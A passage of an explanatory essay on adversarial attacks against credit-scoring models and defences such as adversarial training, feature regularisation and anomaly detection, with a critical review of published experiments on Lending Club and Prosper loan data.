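# Adversarial training, feature-space regularisation and anomaly detection as defences for credit-scoring and other financial models, and their costs

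## Credit-scoring models, how their inputs are manipulated and three kinds of defence

A credit-scoring model uses the data in a loan application to estimate the probability that the applicant will not repay. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use the score to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. Because a better score is worth money, some applicants overstate their income, leave out a debt or attach a forged payslip. A model that receives only numbers scores a false record as if it were true. Adversarial machine learning, which studies models whose inputs people have reason to falsify, offers lenders three kinds of defence. They can train the model on simulated manipulation, limit how far the score responds to features that people can change, or screen applications for signs of tampering. Much of the evidence on these defences comes from loan data, and some comes from related models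 that score card payments, bank transactions or phone records.

### From application to decision

The traditional credit-scoring model is the scorecard, usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each item of data (a "feature") by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. Newer models include neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. They can pick up interactions between features that a weighted sum misses, but they are harder to inspect. With either kind, the lender refuses applicants whose estimated probability of default is above a cut-off, which it sets according to what it earns on a good loan and loses on a bad one.

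A feature's source affects how easily an applicant can manipulate it. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) lists five groups of features that recur in peer-to-peer lending, where a website connects borrowers directly with lenders: demographic data, financial history, employment and income, loan characteristics, and the state of the economy. Applicants cannot control the economy or their date of birth, and a credit bureau supplies the record of past loans and missed payments. But applicants usually report their own income, job, housing costs and loan purpose. These are mutable features, inputs that the applicant can change or misstate.

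Whether a feature is mutable or fixed depends as much on the lender's procedures as on the feature itself. Applicants can freely misstate their income if the lender doesn't compare it with bank data. If the lender does, they can still misstate it by buying a convincing false bank statement. Niewzwaag and colleagues point out that online lenders often serve people with short credit histories, and so rely on the self-reported or weakly verifiable data that are easiest to distort.

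A model's clean performance is how well it does on data that nobody has manipulated. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Credit data are noisy, so real scores are well below 1. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, trained a neural network and a random forest (a common tree ensemble) on records from the American platform Lending Club, and both reached 0.72. The AUC is convenient for comparing models because it does not depend on the cut-off for refusing applicants, but two models with the same AUC may still refuse different people.

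### A scorecard worked through

Suppose a lender uses a logistic scorecard with a cut-off of 20%, and an applicant's true data give a default probability of 22%. The scorecard works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, which here is ln(0.22/0.78), or −1.27. The applicant can alter three of the features, which the lender has scaled from 0 to 1, and shifts each by 0.1 in the favourable direction.

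| Mutable feature | Absolute weight | Change | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job (overstated) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Declared income (overstated) | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Housing costs (understated) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | 2.5 | | 0.25 |

The log-odds fall to −1.52, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%, and the lender approves the loan.

No single false input was enough to bring the applicant below the 20% cut-off. The cut-off lies at log-odds of −1.39, so the applicant needed a fall of only 0.12. Changing all three features by 0.05 would have been enough (19.9%), while changing declared income alone by 0.1 would have left the applicant just above the cut-off, at 20.01%. A change of 0.1 may not be a small lie, however. If the top of the income scale stands for $200,000, it means declaring an extra $20,000 a year.

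The applicant has carried out an evasion attack, which changes the input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong answer, without altering the model or its training data. In a test, the researcher sets in advance the largest change the attack may make, called the perturbation budget and written ε. If the budget applies to each feature separately, an attack can lower this scorecard's log-odds by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. Some researchers instead limit the overall distance between the true and false records, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes. In the example, an overall budget of 0.1 can lower the log-odds by only 0.15, to a probability of 19.5%. Two papers can therefore both report ε = 0.1 but have tested attacks of quite different strength.

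The method in the table is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which moves every feature a full step in the direction that helps the attack most. The gradient lists each feature's slope, which is how fast the model's error grows as that feature changes. On a logistic scorecard the signs of the slopes never change, so one full step is the best attack within the budget. In a neural network the signs can change as the features change, so Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient each time and moves the record back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

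Both methods need access to the model's inner workings. An attack with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack, and one without access to its inner workings is called a black-box attack. A black-box attacker can submit applications and observe the results, or train a substitute model on similar data, attack that, and hope that the same false record also works on the real one.

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack against it. If the lender flags any application in which a mutable feature exceeds the lender's own estimate by more than 0.08, the original attack, with its three shifts of 0.1, fails. An adaptive attacker instead shifts each feature by 0.05 and gets the loan at 19.9% without being flagged. Tests that use only attackers unaware of the defence are therefore much easier to pass.

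The attack success rate is the share of attempted manipulations that change the model's decision within the rules of the test. Robust accuracy is the share of manipulated inputs that the model still gets right. Both depend on which cases are counted. Suppose a model correctly refuses 800 of 1,000 applicants who went on to default, and an attack turns 200 of those refusals into approvals. The attack succeeded on 25% of the refusals, but the model is now wrong about 400 of the 1,000 defaulters, or 40%, because it had already approved 200 of them before the attack.

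### Why a loan application is not a photograph

Researchers developed most of these attacks on images, where changing any pixel slightly still leaves a valid picture of the same thing. Few of the same assumptions hold for loan data, which come as a table with one row per applicant.

The columns hold different types of data. Income is continuous, the number of open accounts is a whole number, and housing status is one of a few categories. This makes it hard to define a "small" change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic review of attacks on tabular models, gives the example of employment status changing from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one cell changes, but the person is now a different credit risk, so a model that changes its decision has not made a mistake.

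Columns also depend on one another. A feature constraint is a rule that every real record obeys, and lending is full of them. The monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record describes an impossible loan, because the instalment should now be $298.93. A single line of code in the lender's system would catch the mismatch. Simonetto and colleagues identified ten such relationships between features in the Lending Club data, seven of them non-linear, along with 94 limits on the range of single features and 19 features that an applicant cannot change. An algorithm that alters the record freely will usually break some of these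 rules, so its success against the model is weak evidence of what an applicant could do.

In feature engineering, the lender computes the model's inputs from the raw application. The applicant reports income and debts, but the model may receive their ratio, the logarithm of one of them, or a comparison with other applicants from the same region. Nobody outside the lender sees the list of features. An applicant who overstates income may unknowingly change four features at once, and cannot change any one of them alone. Simonetto and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, who knows the model, its features and their constraints, and edits the mutable features directly.

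All this makes attacks harder, but it also makes test results harder to interpret. A defence may look strong because the attack used to test it kept producing impossible loans.

### Three kinds of defence

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist manipulation by training it on manipulated examples with their true labels. The lender takes records of past borrowers with known outcomes and alters the features that can change, as a dishonest applicant might. It keeps the original labels, so a borrower who defaulted is still labelled a defaulter after their recorded income is raised by a tenth. Training then minimises the error on the altered records, alone or mixed with the originals. The lender generates new manipulations as the model changes, because those that best fooled an earlier version may no longer work. It has to guess which manipulations to simulate and how large to make them.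 The method also assumes that the altered features don't reflect a real change in the applicant's circumstances. If an applicant really does find a better-paid job, the old label may no longer be correct.

Feature-space regularisation changes the model rather than its training examples. It uses a training penalty, a constraint or a different feature set to limit how much an applicant can gain by changing features. In the worked example, the gain from manipulation was ε times the sum of the weights on mutable features, so the lender can reduce that sum by penalising large weights on those features during training, capping them or dropping the features. If the three weights are halved, the same lies shift the log-odds by 0.125 instead of 0.25. The lender can also add features that tie a mutable item to something harder to fake. Limiting the use of declared income has a drawback, because it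 does help predict who will repay, and honest applicants with good incomes benefit when the model uses it.

Anomaly detection puts a separate filter alongside the credit-scoring model. The filter flags inputs that look unlike genuine ones, so that the lender can reject them, check them by hand or send them to another model. It may check the application itself, for example for an income far out of line with the occupation, or check how the model arrived at its score. A lender can add the filter without retraining or revalidating the main model. But the filter can also flag honest applicants whose applications are unusual, and an adaptive attacker will try to make false records look ordinary.

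### How much people misstate

Industry bodies and credit bureaus count application fraud in different ways. In Britain, lenders and other members report cases to a national database run by the fraud-prevention service Cifas. Cifas records a "false application" when a genuine person gives false information or omits key details, and identity fraud when somebody uses another person's details. Its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year, of which 59% were identity fraud. Mortgage Soup's *Mortgage fraud rises across every category* (2026), a trade report on the same data, gives 6,368 false applications, under 3% of the total and 26% fewer than a year before. But false loan applications rose by a third to 895, and false mortgage applications rose by 4% to 691.

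What people falsify depends on the product and can change quickly. In British data for 2025 from the credit bureau Experian, first-party fraud, in which applicants use their own name, made up 29% of cases. Nearly half of those applicants had hidden a bad credit history, and only 6.2% of the cases relied on false documents. In mortgages, the main problem was misstated employment and income, according to Experian's *UK Fraud Index*. The index values all fraudulent applications confirmed in 2025, including identity fraud, at £1.68 billion. In Canadian data from Equifax, another bureau, falsified financial information rose from 1.5% of first-party cases in banking and deposits at the end of 2024 to 21% a year later, while fraud rates for mortgages and car loans fell.

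The usual source for American mortgages is Cotality, a vendor of fraud-detection software. Its *Mortgage fraud risk rises due to high mortgage rates* (2026) estimates that 1 in 119 applications in the second quarter of 2026 showed signs of fraud, and 1 in 44 among those for investment properties. Baynes (2026), in *A new category leads mortgage fraud risk gains in Q3*, reported a further rise in the following quarter. These figures come from Cotality's own predictive model, so they measure suspected rather than proven fraud, and the company has a commercial interest in them. In April 2026, officials at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages, told Inside Mortgage Finance that fraud remained rare but was growing more sophisticated.

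The rarity of fraud is a particular problem for anomaly detection, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If Cotality's estimate is right, 11,900 applications contain 100 fraudulent ones. A filter that catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would also flag 590 honest applications, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Fraud teams already have a version of this problem. In Experian's data, 63% of cases were suspected and never confirmed.

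These counts exclude undetected lies and do not show how closely applicants tailored their lies to the lender's model. Individual cases suggest rather blunt methods. In one complaint before Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, the mortgage application declared an income about £4,000 higher than the salary payment of £1,364 on what the applicant called his genuine bank statements. The declared income was almost four times the salary payment, a change far outside the budgets of about a tenth in the example above. New Zealand Police's *Mortgage Fraud* (2026) describes organised schemes that misstate income, employment, assets, debts and the source of the deposit, often at several banks and with the help of the same third parties. People who run such a scheme can learn by repetition what gets through, which is in effect a slow black-box attack.

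### The dispute over realistic attackers

Academic work has concentrated on more refined attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four databases in early 2025, followed up citations, and found 53 studies that proposed 61 attacks on tabular models. Only five of the studies dealt specifically with finance, while 19 concerned cybersecurity and 24 concerned tabular data in general. Black-box attacks outnumbered white-box ones, 32 to 23.

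All 53 studies measured how often their attack fooled the model, but far fewer examined whether it would work against a real lender. Although 44 paid some attention to whether the altered record could exist, only 28 enforced relationships between features, and 13 of those also limited each feature's type and range and barred changes to immutable features. Eleven assessed whether the record would look plausible to an expert. Only 19 tested their attack on a defended model, and 15 of these used a single defence, nearly always some form of adversarial training. The review excluded papers mainly about defences, so the figure of 19 understates how much defences have been tested. Still, most published attacks on tabular data come with no evidence of how a defence would fare against them.

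Some security researchers doubt that the refined attacks matter in practice. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial machine learning a low priority. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, that stemmed from gradient calculations. They also examined data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites, which are built to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority resembled nothing in its training data, and in a small sample of the others the researchers found decades-old tricks.

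Apruzzese and colleagues also base their case on the effort and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to slip phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Academic papers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the hours that people spend. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave any cost in money. Apruzzese and colleagues add that an attacker has to get past a whole system, not just a model. Facebook's spam filter, one of their cases, has four layers, and the outer ones stop most attacks before deep learning is used. A loan application likewise goes through identity checks, a credit bureau search and sometimes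 an underwriter's review.

Later papers have taken up the argument. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, found that academics with no malicious purpose had carried out some of them, and matched the cases with ordinary design measures that could have reduced the risk. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) made the same argument about network intrusion detection, on the grounds that real attackers have no access to the model's gradients and that blind changes to the input take less effort. There is some evidence, however, that attackers go beyond one-off lies. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on interviews with practitioners, found signs of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in use.

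The absence of recorded gradient attacks does not establish that none happen, because an application falsified this way would look like any other and no incident report would mention the method. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answer in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their strongest examples also come from phishing and spam, where an attacker can try thousands of times a day. A mortgage applicant has fewer attempts, which favours guesswork over search, but has much more to gain from each one.

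A better reason to keep using gradient attacks in the laboratory, even if nobody uses them in practice, is that a white-box attack measures the worst case, as Dyrmishi and colleagues put it. A model that withstands it will withstand any other attack within the same budget. On the scorecard above, no applicant who stays within a budget of 0.1 per feature can lower the log-odds by more than 0.25, whether they guess, copy a friend's successful application or bribe an employee for the weights.

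That reasoning holds only if the attack finds the worst case, as it does for a logistic scorecard. With a neural network, PGD may get stuck, and some defences only make the gradient useless, so the model looks robust while other attacks still work, a problem called gradient masking. Tree ensembles, whose outputs jump from one value to another, have no useful gradient and need other methods of attack. The reasoning also doesn't cover lies larger than the budget, and declaring four times one's actual salary exceeds any budget researchers normally test. Income verification, rather than the model, should be the first defence against such lies.

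So both kinds of test are useful to a lender, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are common. A lender would most like to know how much money a defence saves, but only one of the 53 studies in the review measured an attack by the bank's losses.

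## Adversarial training on Lending Club and Prosper loans

The objective of adversarial training can be written in one line, and its effect on a logistic scorecard can be derived exactly. This result also helps in judging experiments on real loans, some of which report gains too large to be true.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make a model's average error on past loans as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the average error smallest after an attacker has done the worst to every record:

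min over θ of the average over all loans of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a borrower's record, y is the outcome of the loan, f_θ is the model and L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the record. Each entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε, and must be zero for any feature the applicant cannot alter. Madry and colleagues' 2017 work on images made this "min-max" form standard.

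Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the lender approximates it with an attack. FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes one full step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

PGD repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, "sign" keeps only whether it is positive or negative for each feature, and Π brings the record back within the budget. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, PGD needs ten steps to reach the edge of the budget, and further steps can change the direction of the perturbation.

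Training then runs as a loop:

1. Take a batch of past loans with known outcomes.
2. Attack the model in its current state to obtain an altered copy of each record.
3. Give the copies their original labels and calculate the model's error on them, alone or together with the originals.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that error.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

The main drawback of adversarial training is the computing time it takes. PGD with 40 steps needs 40 gradient calculations per record before the model trains on it. Tree ensembles need a different procedure.

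Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. If the lender generates the altered records once and reuses them, training no longer includes the maximisation in the formula, and the model trains only against a fixed set of falsified records.

### What it does to a scorecard

The inner maximum has an exact solution for a logistic scorecard. Let y be +1 for a defaulted loan and −1 for a repaid one, and let z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b be the log-odds of default. The margin m = y·z is positive when z has the same sign as y, and the loss on one loan is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

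A change δ alters the margin by y·Σwᵢδᵢ. The attacker wants this sum to be as negative as possible and can set each entry separately, so the best choice is δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). Every feature then takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin, and the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(−(m − ε·Σ|wᵢ|)))

The formula no longer contains an attacker, which leaves ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. If the attack can change only the mutable features, only their weights are penalised. In the earlier scorecard, those weights add up to 2.5, so an attack budget of 0.1 reduces every margin by 0.25. If the applicant with a 22% default probability defaults, the training loss on that loan rises from 1.51 to 1.71. Training reduces the penalty by shrinking weights, especially those on features that improve predictions little relative to the penalty they add.

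The lasso adds a penalty on Σ|wᵢ| to a regression that is the same however confident the predictions are. Adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss, so it shrinks for loans that the model already classifies with a large margin. Most defaulters look much like people who repaid, so credit data contain few such loans and the penalty applies to most of the portfolio.

If the lender adds one fixed shift d to every defaulter's record and never recalculates it, a defaulter's margin becomes m + Σwᵢdᵢ. The sum has no absolute values, so it can be positive. If d raises declared income by 0.1, a model with a weight of −1.2 on income loses 0.12 of margin, but a model with a weight of +1.2 gains 0.12. Training can therefore turn the overstated income into evidence of default. An attack recalculated for the new weight would lower declared income instead, and the gain would vanish.

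### The Twente experiment

Niewzwaag and colleagues at the University of Twente ran the broadest test of adversarial training on peer-to-peer loans. They started with 396,030 Lending Club loans and trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a transformer (a neural network that learns which features to weigh against one another).

They tested each model with four attacks. FGSM and PGD had a budget of ε = 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, and PGD took 40 steps of 0.01. DeepFool has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that moves a record across the model's decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise sets a tenth of the values to their minimum or maximum without using the model, so it resembles careless data entry more than deliberate falsification.

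The attacks could alter annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance on credit cards and other revolving credit, and the share of available credit in use. The list of mutable features also includes loan purpose and ZIP code, but FGSM and PGD evidently did not change those two, because a step of 0.1 on a yes-or-no column would produce a fractional category, which the paper rules out. Salt-and-pepper noise could swap one category for another. Nothing required the attacks to lower the debt-to-income ratio when they raised income, so an altered record could easily break a feature constraint.

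For each kind of model, the researchers trained one version on clean data and five on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% manipulated records. Four of those five used one attack each, and the fifth used all four. They then tested every version against every attack. The transformer's AUCs are below. FGSM and PGD share a column because their figures were the same to three decimals.

| Training data | Clean test | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
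|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Without a defence, FGSM does moderate damage. The AUC falls from 0.905 to 0.868, and recall (the share of defaulters the model catches) falls from 75.9% to 65.6%. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, the attack gets some 1,270 previously refused defaulters approved, a success rate of about 14%. Restricting the attack to a few features limits the harm considerably. In tuning trials where FGSM could change every feature, the AUC fell to 0.78 with the same budget and to 0.18, far worse than guessing, with a budget of 0.4.

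After FGSM training, the transformer's AUC under FGSM was 0.980, and its AUC on clean data was almost unchanged at 0.901. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that the two neural models gained robustness without sacrificing clean performance. This robustness did not extend to salt-and-pepper noise, under which the FGSM-trained transformer's AUC was 0.858, slightly below the undefended model's 0.864. Training on the noise raised the AUC under noise to 0.879 but did not help against FGSM.

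Mixed training gave the transformer the most even results, and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it to lenders who do not know which attack to expect. It worked less well for the other models. Under FGSM, the neural network scored 0.912 after mixed training, compared with 0.952 after FGSM training alone, and the logistic regression scored 0.929, compared with 0.947.

The study also reports strong transfer between FGSM and PGD, but this result is not very informative because the two attacks produced practically the same records. They always do on a logistic regression, and the undefended transformer's results are also identical under both attacks.

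The clean AUC does not show that adversarial training changes who gets a loan. At the cut-off used, the FGSM-trained transformer flags 68.4% of defaulters with unaltered applications, down from 75.9%, and refuses fewer people who would have repaid. In a test set of this size, that means roughly 900 more bad loans and 2,300 more good ones. Accuracy rises from 0.824 to 0.846 because good borrowers are the majority. A lender could move the cut-off to restore the old balance, but one who looked only at accuracy would not see that defaults had risen.

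### An AUC that rises under attack

The FGSM-trained transformer's AUC is 0.901 without an attack and 0.980 under attack, so the test cannot have measured the worst case. An applicant who finds that every available false entry worsens the score can submit the true record instead, which means the worst-case attack cannot raise the AUC above its clean value.

As a partial explanation, Niewzwaag and colleagues write that FGSM and PGD shift the mutable features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise, making manipulated defaulters easier to pick out. DeepFool's changes vary from record to record, and the researchers regard the smaller gains from DeepFool training as real improvements in robustness.

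Their result tables suggest why recognising the shift helps so much. The undefended transformer approves 84.0% of the borrowers who repaid, both on clean data and under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. Only salt-and-pepper noise changes the figure, to 80.8%. The three calculated attacks therefore seem to have altered only defaulters' records, which fits the stated aim of making charged-off loans look fully paid. If the training data followed the same pattern, every manipulated record in them belonged to a defaulter, so a model could identify those defaulters by detecting the manipulation.

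The change may not have been hard to spot. The middle half of borrowers had revolving balances between $6,025 and $19,620, on a scale that ran to $1.74 million before the researchers removed outliers. Even if they had cut the scale off at $250,000, a shift of a tenth of the scale would be $25,000, which is more than the width of that middle range.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described a similar problem in image classifiers. Classifiers trained on one-step attacks could do better on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attack used the true label to calculate a simple, predictable change to the image, and the classifier learned to infer the label from that change. The researchers advised against measuring robustness with attacks of that kind. The leak in the loan experiment is simpler, since the presence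 of any change reveals the label.

The Twente researchers do not say whether they recalculated the attacks against each defended model, which matters just as much. The logistic regression results show almost conclusively that they did not. After FGSM training, the model catches 71.0% of defaulters on clean data and 86.8% under FGSM. As the derivation shows, an attack aimed at that model could only lower each defaulter's log-odds, so recall could not have risen. The manipulated records must have been made for some other model, most likely the undefended one. They act like the fixed shift d above, which the model can learn to use in the lender's favour.

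The experiment therefore did not include an adaptive attacker. An applicant who knew about the defence would do better to tell the truth, because the FGSM-trained transformer catches 94.4% of defaulters who lie in the expected way but 68.4% of those who do not lie. A lie in another direction might be caught even less often.

A model that detects an old trick is still useful to a lender whose applicants copy one another. But the figure of 0.980 also depends on every defaulter lying and no good borrower doing so. Applicants do not know whether they will repay, and some who do repay will have rounded up their income. Once both groups exaggerate, exaggeration no longer reveals the outcome, and a model that had learned to treat it as a sign of default would refuse some people who would have repaid.

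The results for the neural network trained on DeepFool are more believable. Its AUC is 0.900 on clean data, 0.901 under DeepFool and 0.888 under FGSM, while the undefended network scores 0.878 under DeepFool and 0.873 under FGSM. If these attacks were also generated against the undefended model, however, the improvement shows resistance to adversarial inputs designed for a different model, like those a black-box attacker would create using a substitute model.

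### The budget in dollars

The highest income on file was $8,706,582 and the lowest was zero, so without filtering, a shift of 0.1 would have been about $870,000. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling, but the paper does not give the cut-off for income, which determines how large a misstatement the shift represents.

The published quartiles show that a quarter of borrowers declared $90,000 or more, and the filters were meant to keep most of the data, so the shift can hardly have been less than $9,000. If the cut-off was $250,000, the shift was about $25,000, or 39% of the median income of $64,000. If it was $1 million, the shift was $100,000. Testing a lie of a tenth of the median income would have required a scale ending at $64,000, which would have excluded half the borrowers.

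The same ε also allows a larger relative misstatement for applicants with lower incomes. A shift of $25,000 more than doubles an income of $20,000 but adds an eighth to one of $200,000. A budget set as a percentage of each applicant's income would be easier to justify, and a lender could compare it with the discrepancies that its verification staff find.

### Why the clean score is so high

The clean AUC of 0.905 is oddly high, since Simonetto and colleagues' models reached only 0.72 on Lending Club data. A better model cannot explain the difference, because even plain logistic regression scored about 0.90 in the Twente study.

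The data may come from a modified version of Lending Club's records. *Predicting Loan Repayment* (2024), a student's notebook, uses a Lending Club file with the same 396,030 loans and the same percentages of missing values, and prepares it in much the same way. Course notes on Jovian, a site for learning data science, describe the file as a special version with extra feature engineering. It contains full addresses, although its dictionary lists only the first three digits of the ZIP code. The addresses are clearly invented, because ZIP code 05113 appears on a navy ship and in South Dakota, West Virginia, Utah and Vermont.

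Invented addresses should not help a model predict repayment unless whoever made them used the loan's outcome, in which case they would help a great deal. A column that revealed the outcome of 40% of defaulted loans and 40% of repaid loans would raise an AUC of 0.72 to about 0.90. The Twente models used ZIP code as a feature, and a table of default rates by ZIP code would quickly show whether the addresses leak the outcome.

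The noise tests support the same conclusion. Salt-and-pepper noise, which can swap ZIP codes, lowered the transformer's AUC by 0.041 on Lending Club. On loans from Prosper, another American platform, the researchers used the borrower's state instead of the ZIP code, and the noise lowered the AUC by 0.003.

Leaks of this kind are common in public credit data and can be hard to find. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public credit-default datasets, removed 31 columns from the lender Bondora's data because they contained information from after the loan was made. An older rule, which drops any column with an AUC above 0.95 on its own, caught only one. The other 30 together predicted the outcome perfectly, while the 46 features known on the day of the loan gave an AUC of 0.768.

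If ZIP code leaks the outcome, the attack results on Lending Club are hard to interpret. Many predictions would rest on a column that FGSM and PGD never changed, so undefended models would look more robust than they are.

### The Prosper replication

The Prosper experiment is therefore more informative, although it is much smaller, with about 3,900 loans in each test set. Niewzwaag and colleagues kept the models, attacks and budgets the same and changed only the features. Clean AUCs were 0.70 to 0.71, about what other researchers get from loan data.

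| Model | Undefended, clean | Undefended, FGSM | FGSM-trained, clean | FGSM-trained, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Neural network | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| Transformer | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.699 | 0.712 |

The attacks degrade the undefended models more on Prosper than on Lending Club. FGSM lowers the neural network's AUC by 0.11, compared with less than 0.03 on Lending Club, and DeepFool lowers it to 0.545, not far above chance. Training on FGSM examples brings the logistic regression and the transformer back to about their AUC on clean data. They end up 0.006 and 0.013 above it, respectively, but these differences are no larger than the variation between test sets.

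The neural network again shows the warning sign, with an AUC under FGSM of 0.811 after training, well above its 0.705 on clean data. Training on PGD raises the AUC under FGSM to 0.827. The leak through the altered records is therefore not specific to the Lending Club data.

Defences again transferred poorly between the calculated attacks and the noise. With salt-and-pepper training, the neural network scored 0.589 under FGSM, the same as with no defence. With mixed training, it scored 0.761 under FGSM, 0.759 under DeepFool and 0.699 on clean data. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that mixed training was no longer the best choice against every attack, because training on a single gradient attack did better against the gradient attacks and DeepFool.

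Adding 20% manipulated records to the training data had little effect on performance on clean Prosper data. After FGSM training, the transformer lost 0.012 of AUC, the logistic regression lost 0.007, and the neural network gained 0.007. These results are the most reliable part of the experiment because they do not depend on how the researchers built the attacks. How much protection a lender gets remains unclear, because an adaptive attack would probably have produced lower figures than those in the last column.

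### A much smaller gain

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports a far more modest result. The model was a small neural network that predicts credit default. The attacks were untargeted, so they altered records from both classes, pushing good borrowers' scores up and defaulters' scores down. Training used PGD to generate new adversarial examples at every step. The paper specifies that all attacks use the current model's gradients, which suggests that the defended model was tested against an attack made for it.

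PGD lowered the undefended model's AUC from 0.735 on clean data to 0.658, and the adversarially trained model's from 0.743 to 0.666. Adversarial training raised AUC by 0.008 both on clean data and under attack, but the drop under PGD was 0.077 for both models, so by this measure training did not make the model more robust.

Calibration improved much more. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of borrowers given a 10% default probability do default. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. PGD raised this error from 0.045 to 0.081 in the undefended model, while the defended model's error under attack was about 0.03. One plausible reason is the penalty on large weights, which has a counterpart in neural networks and makes scores less extreme. Lenders use default probabilities to set interest rates and reserves, so better calibration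 is valuable even if the ranking of applicants does not improve.

Baviskar set the budget at ε = 0.05 standard deviations. Lending Club incomes have a standard deviation of $61,638, so this budget would let an applicant misstate income by about $3,100. The figure of 0.05 is half the Twente budget, but the change it allows in dollars is probably a small fraction of Twente's. With a budget of 0.10, the undefended model's AUC fell to about 0.56.

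Baviskar is one of the few researchers to report the effect of attacks as financial losses. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the amount owed, times the share of it that the lender would lose. PGD raised the portfolio's total expected loss from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units, about 5%. Value at risk, the loss that the portfolio stays below in 95% of cases, rose by 2%, and the average loss in the remaining 5% rose by less than 1%.

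These figures appear to come from the model's own predicted default probabilities rather than from losses to fraud. If so, expected loss rose because the attack raised the predictions on average, which an untargeted attack will do when most borrowers are good. Dishonest applicants would push the predictions down, so the lender's forecast losses would fall while its actual losses grew. The paper states that adversarial training reduced expected loss under attack but doesn't give the amount.

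The study deserves little weight because it is a preprint by a single independent researcher, does not name its dataset, and has a placeholder instead of an identifying number in one of its references. It is most useful as a counterexample, because the very large gains disappear when the altered records do not reveal the label and the attack adapts to the model.

### Models that compare borrowers with one another

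*Graph neural networks for credit default prediction*, in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, applied adversarial training to a graph neural network. The model links each borrower to those with the most similar financial and demographic data, and scores an applicant partly from these neighbours' records. In principle, this should reduce the effect of false information, since an applicant who inflates their income does not change the neighbours' data.

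The study compared two such designs under FGSM and PGD attacks. One, a graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Attention-based models kept more of their predictive power under attack. Adversarial training made the models more stable without lowering performance on clean data, and the trained graph models outperformed logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The abstract does not give the size of these effects.

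How far a lender could rely on the graph model's robustness depends on how the links change when an applicant lies. The model chooses neighbours by similarity, and for a new applicant the lender can judge similarity only from the record that the applicant submitted. A false income can therefore also link the applicant to safer borrowers, whose records would then make the applicant look safer too. A test that changes the features but holds the links fixed leaves out this effect and makes the graph model look more robust than it is.

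## Attacks that obey loan arithmetic, and added features as a defence

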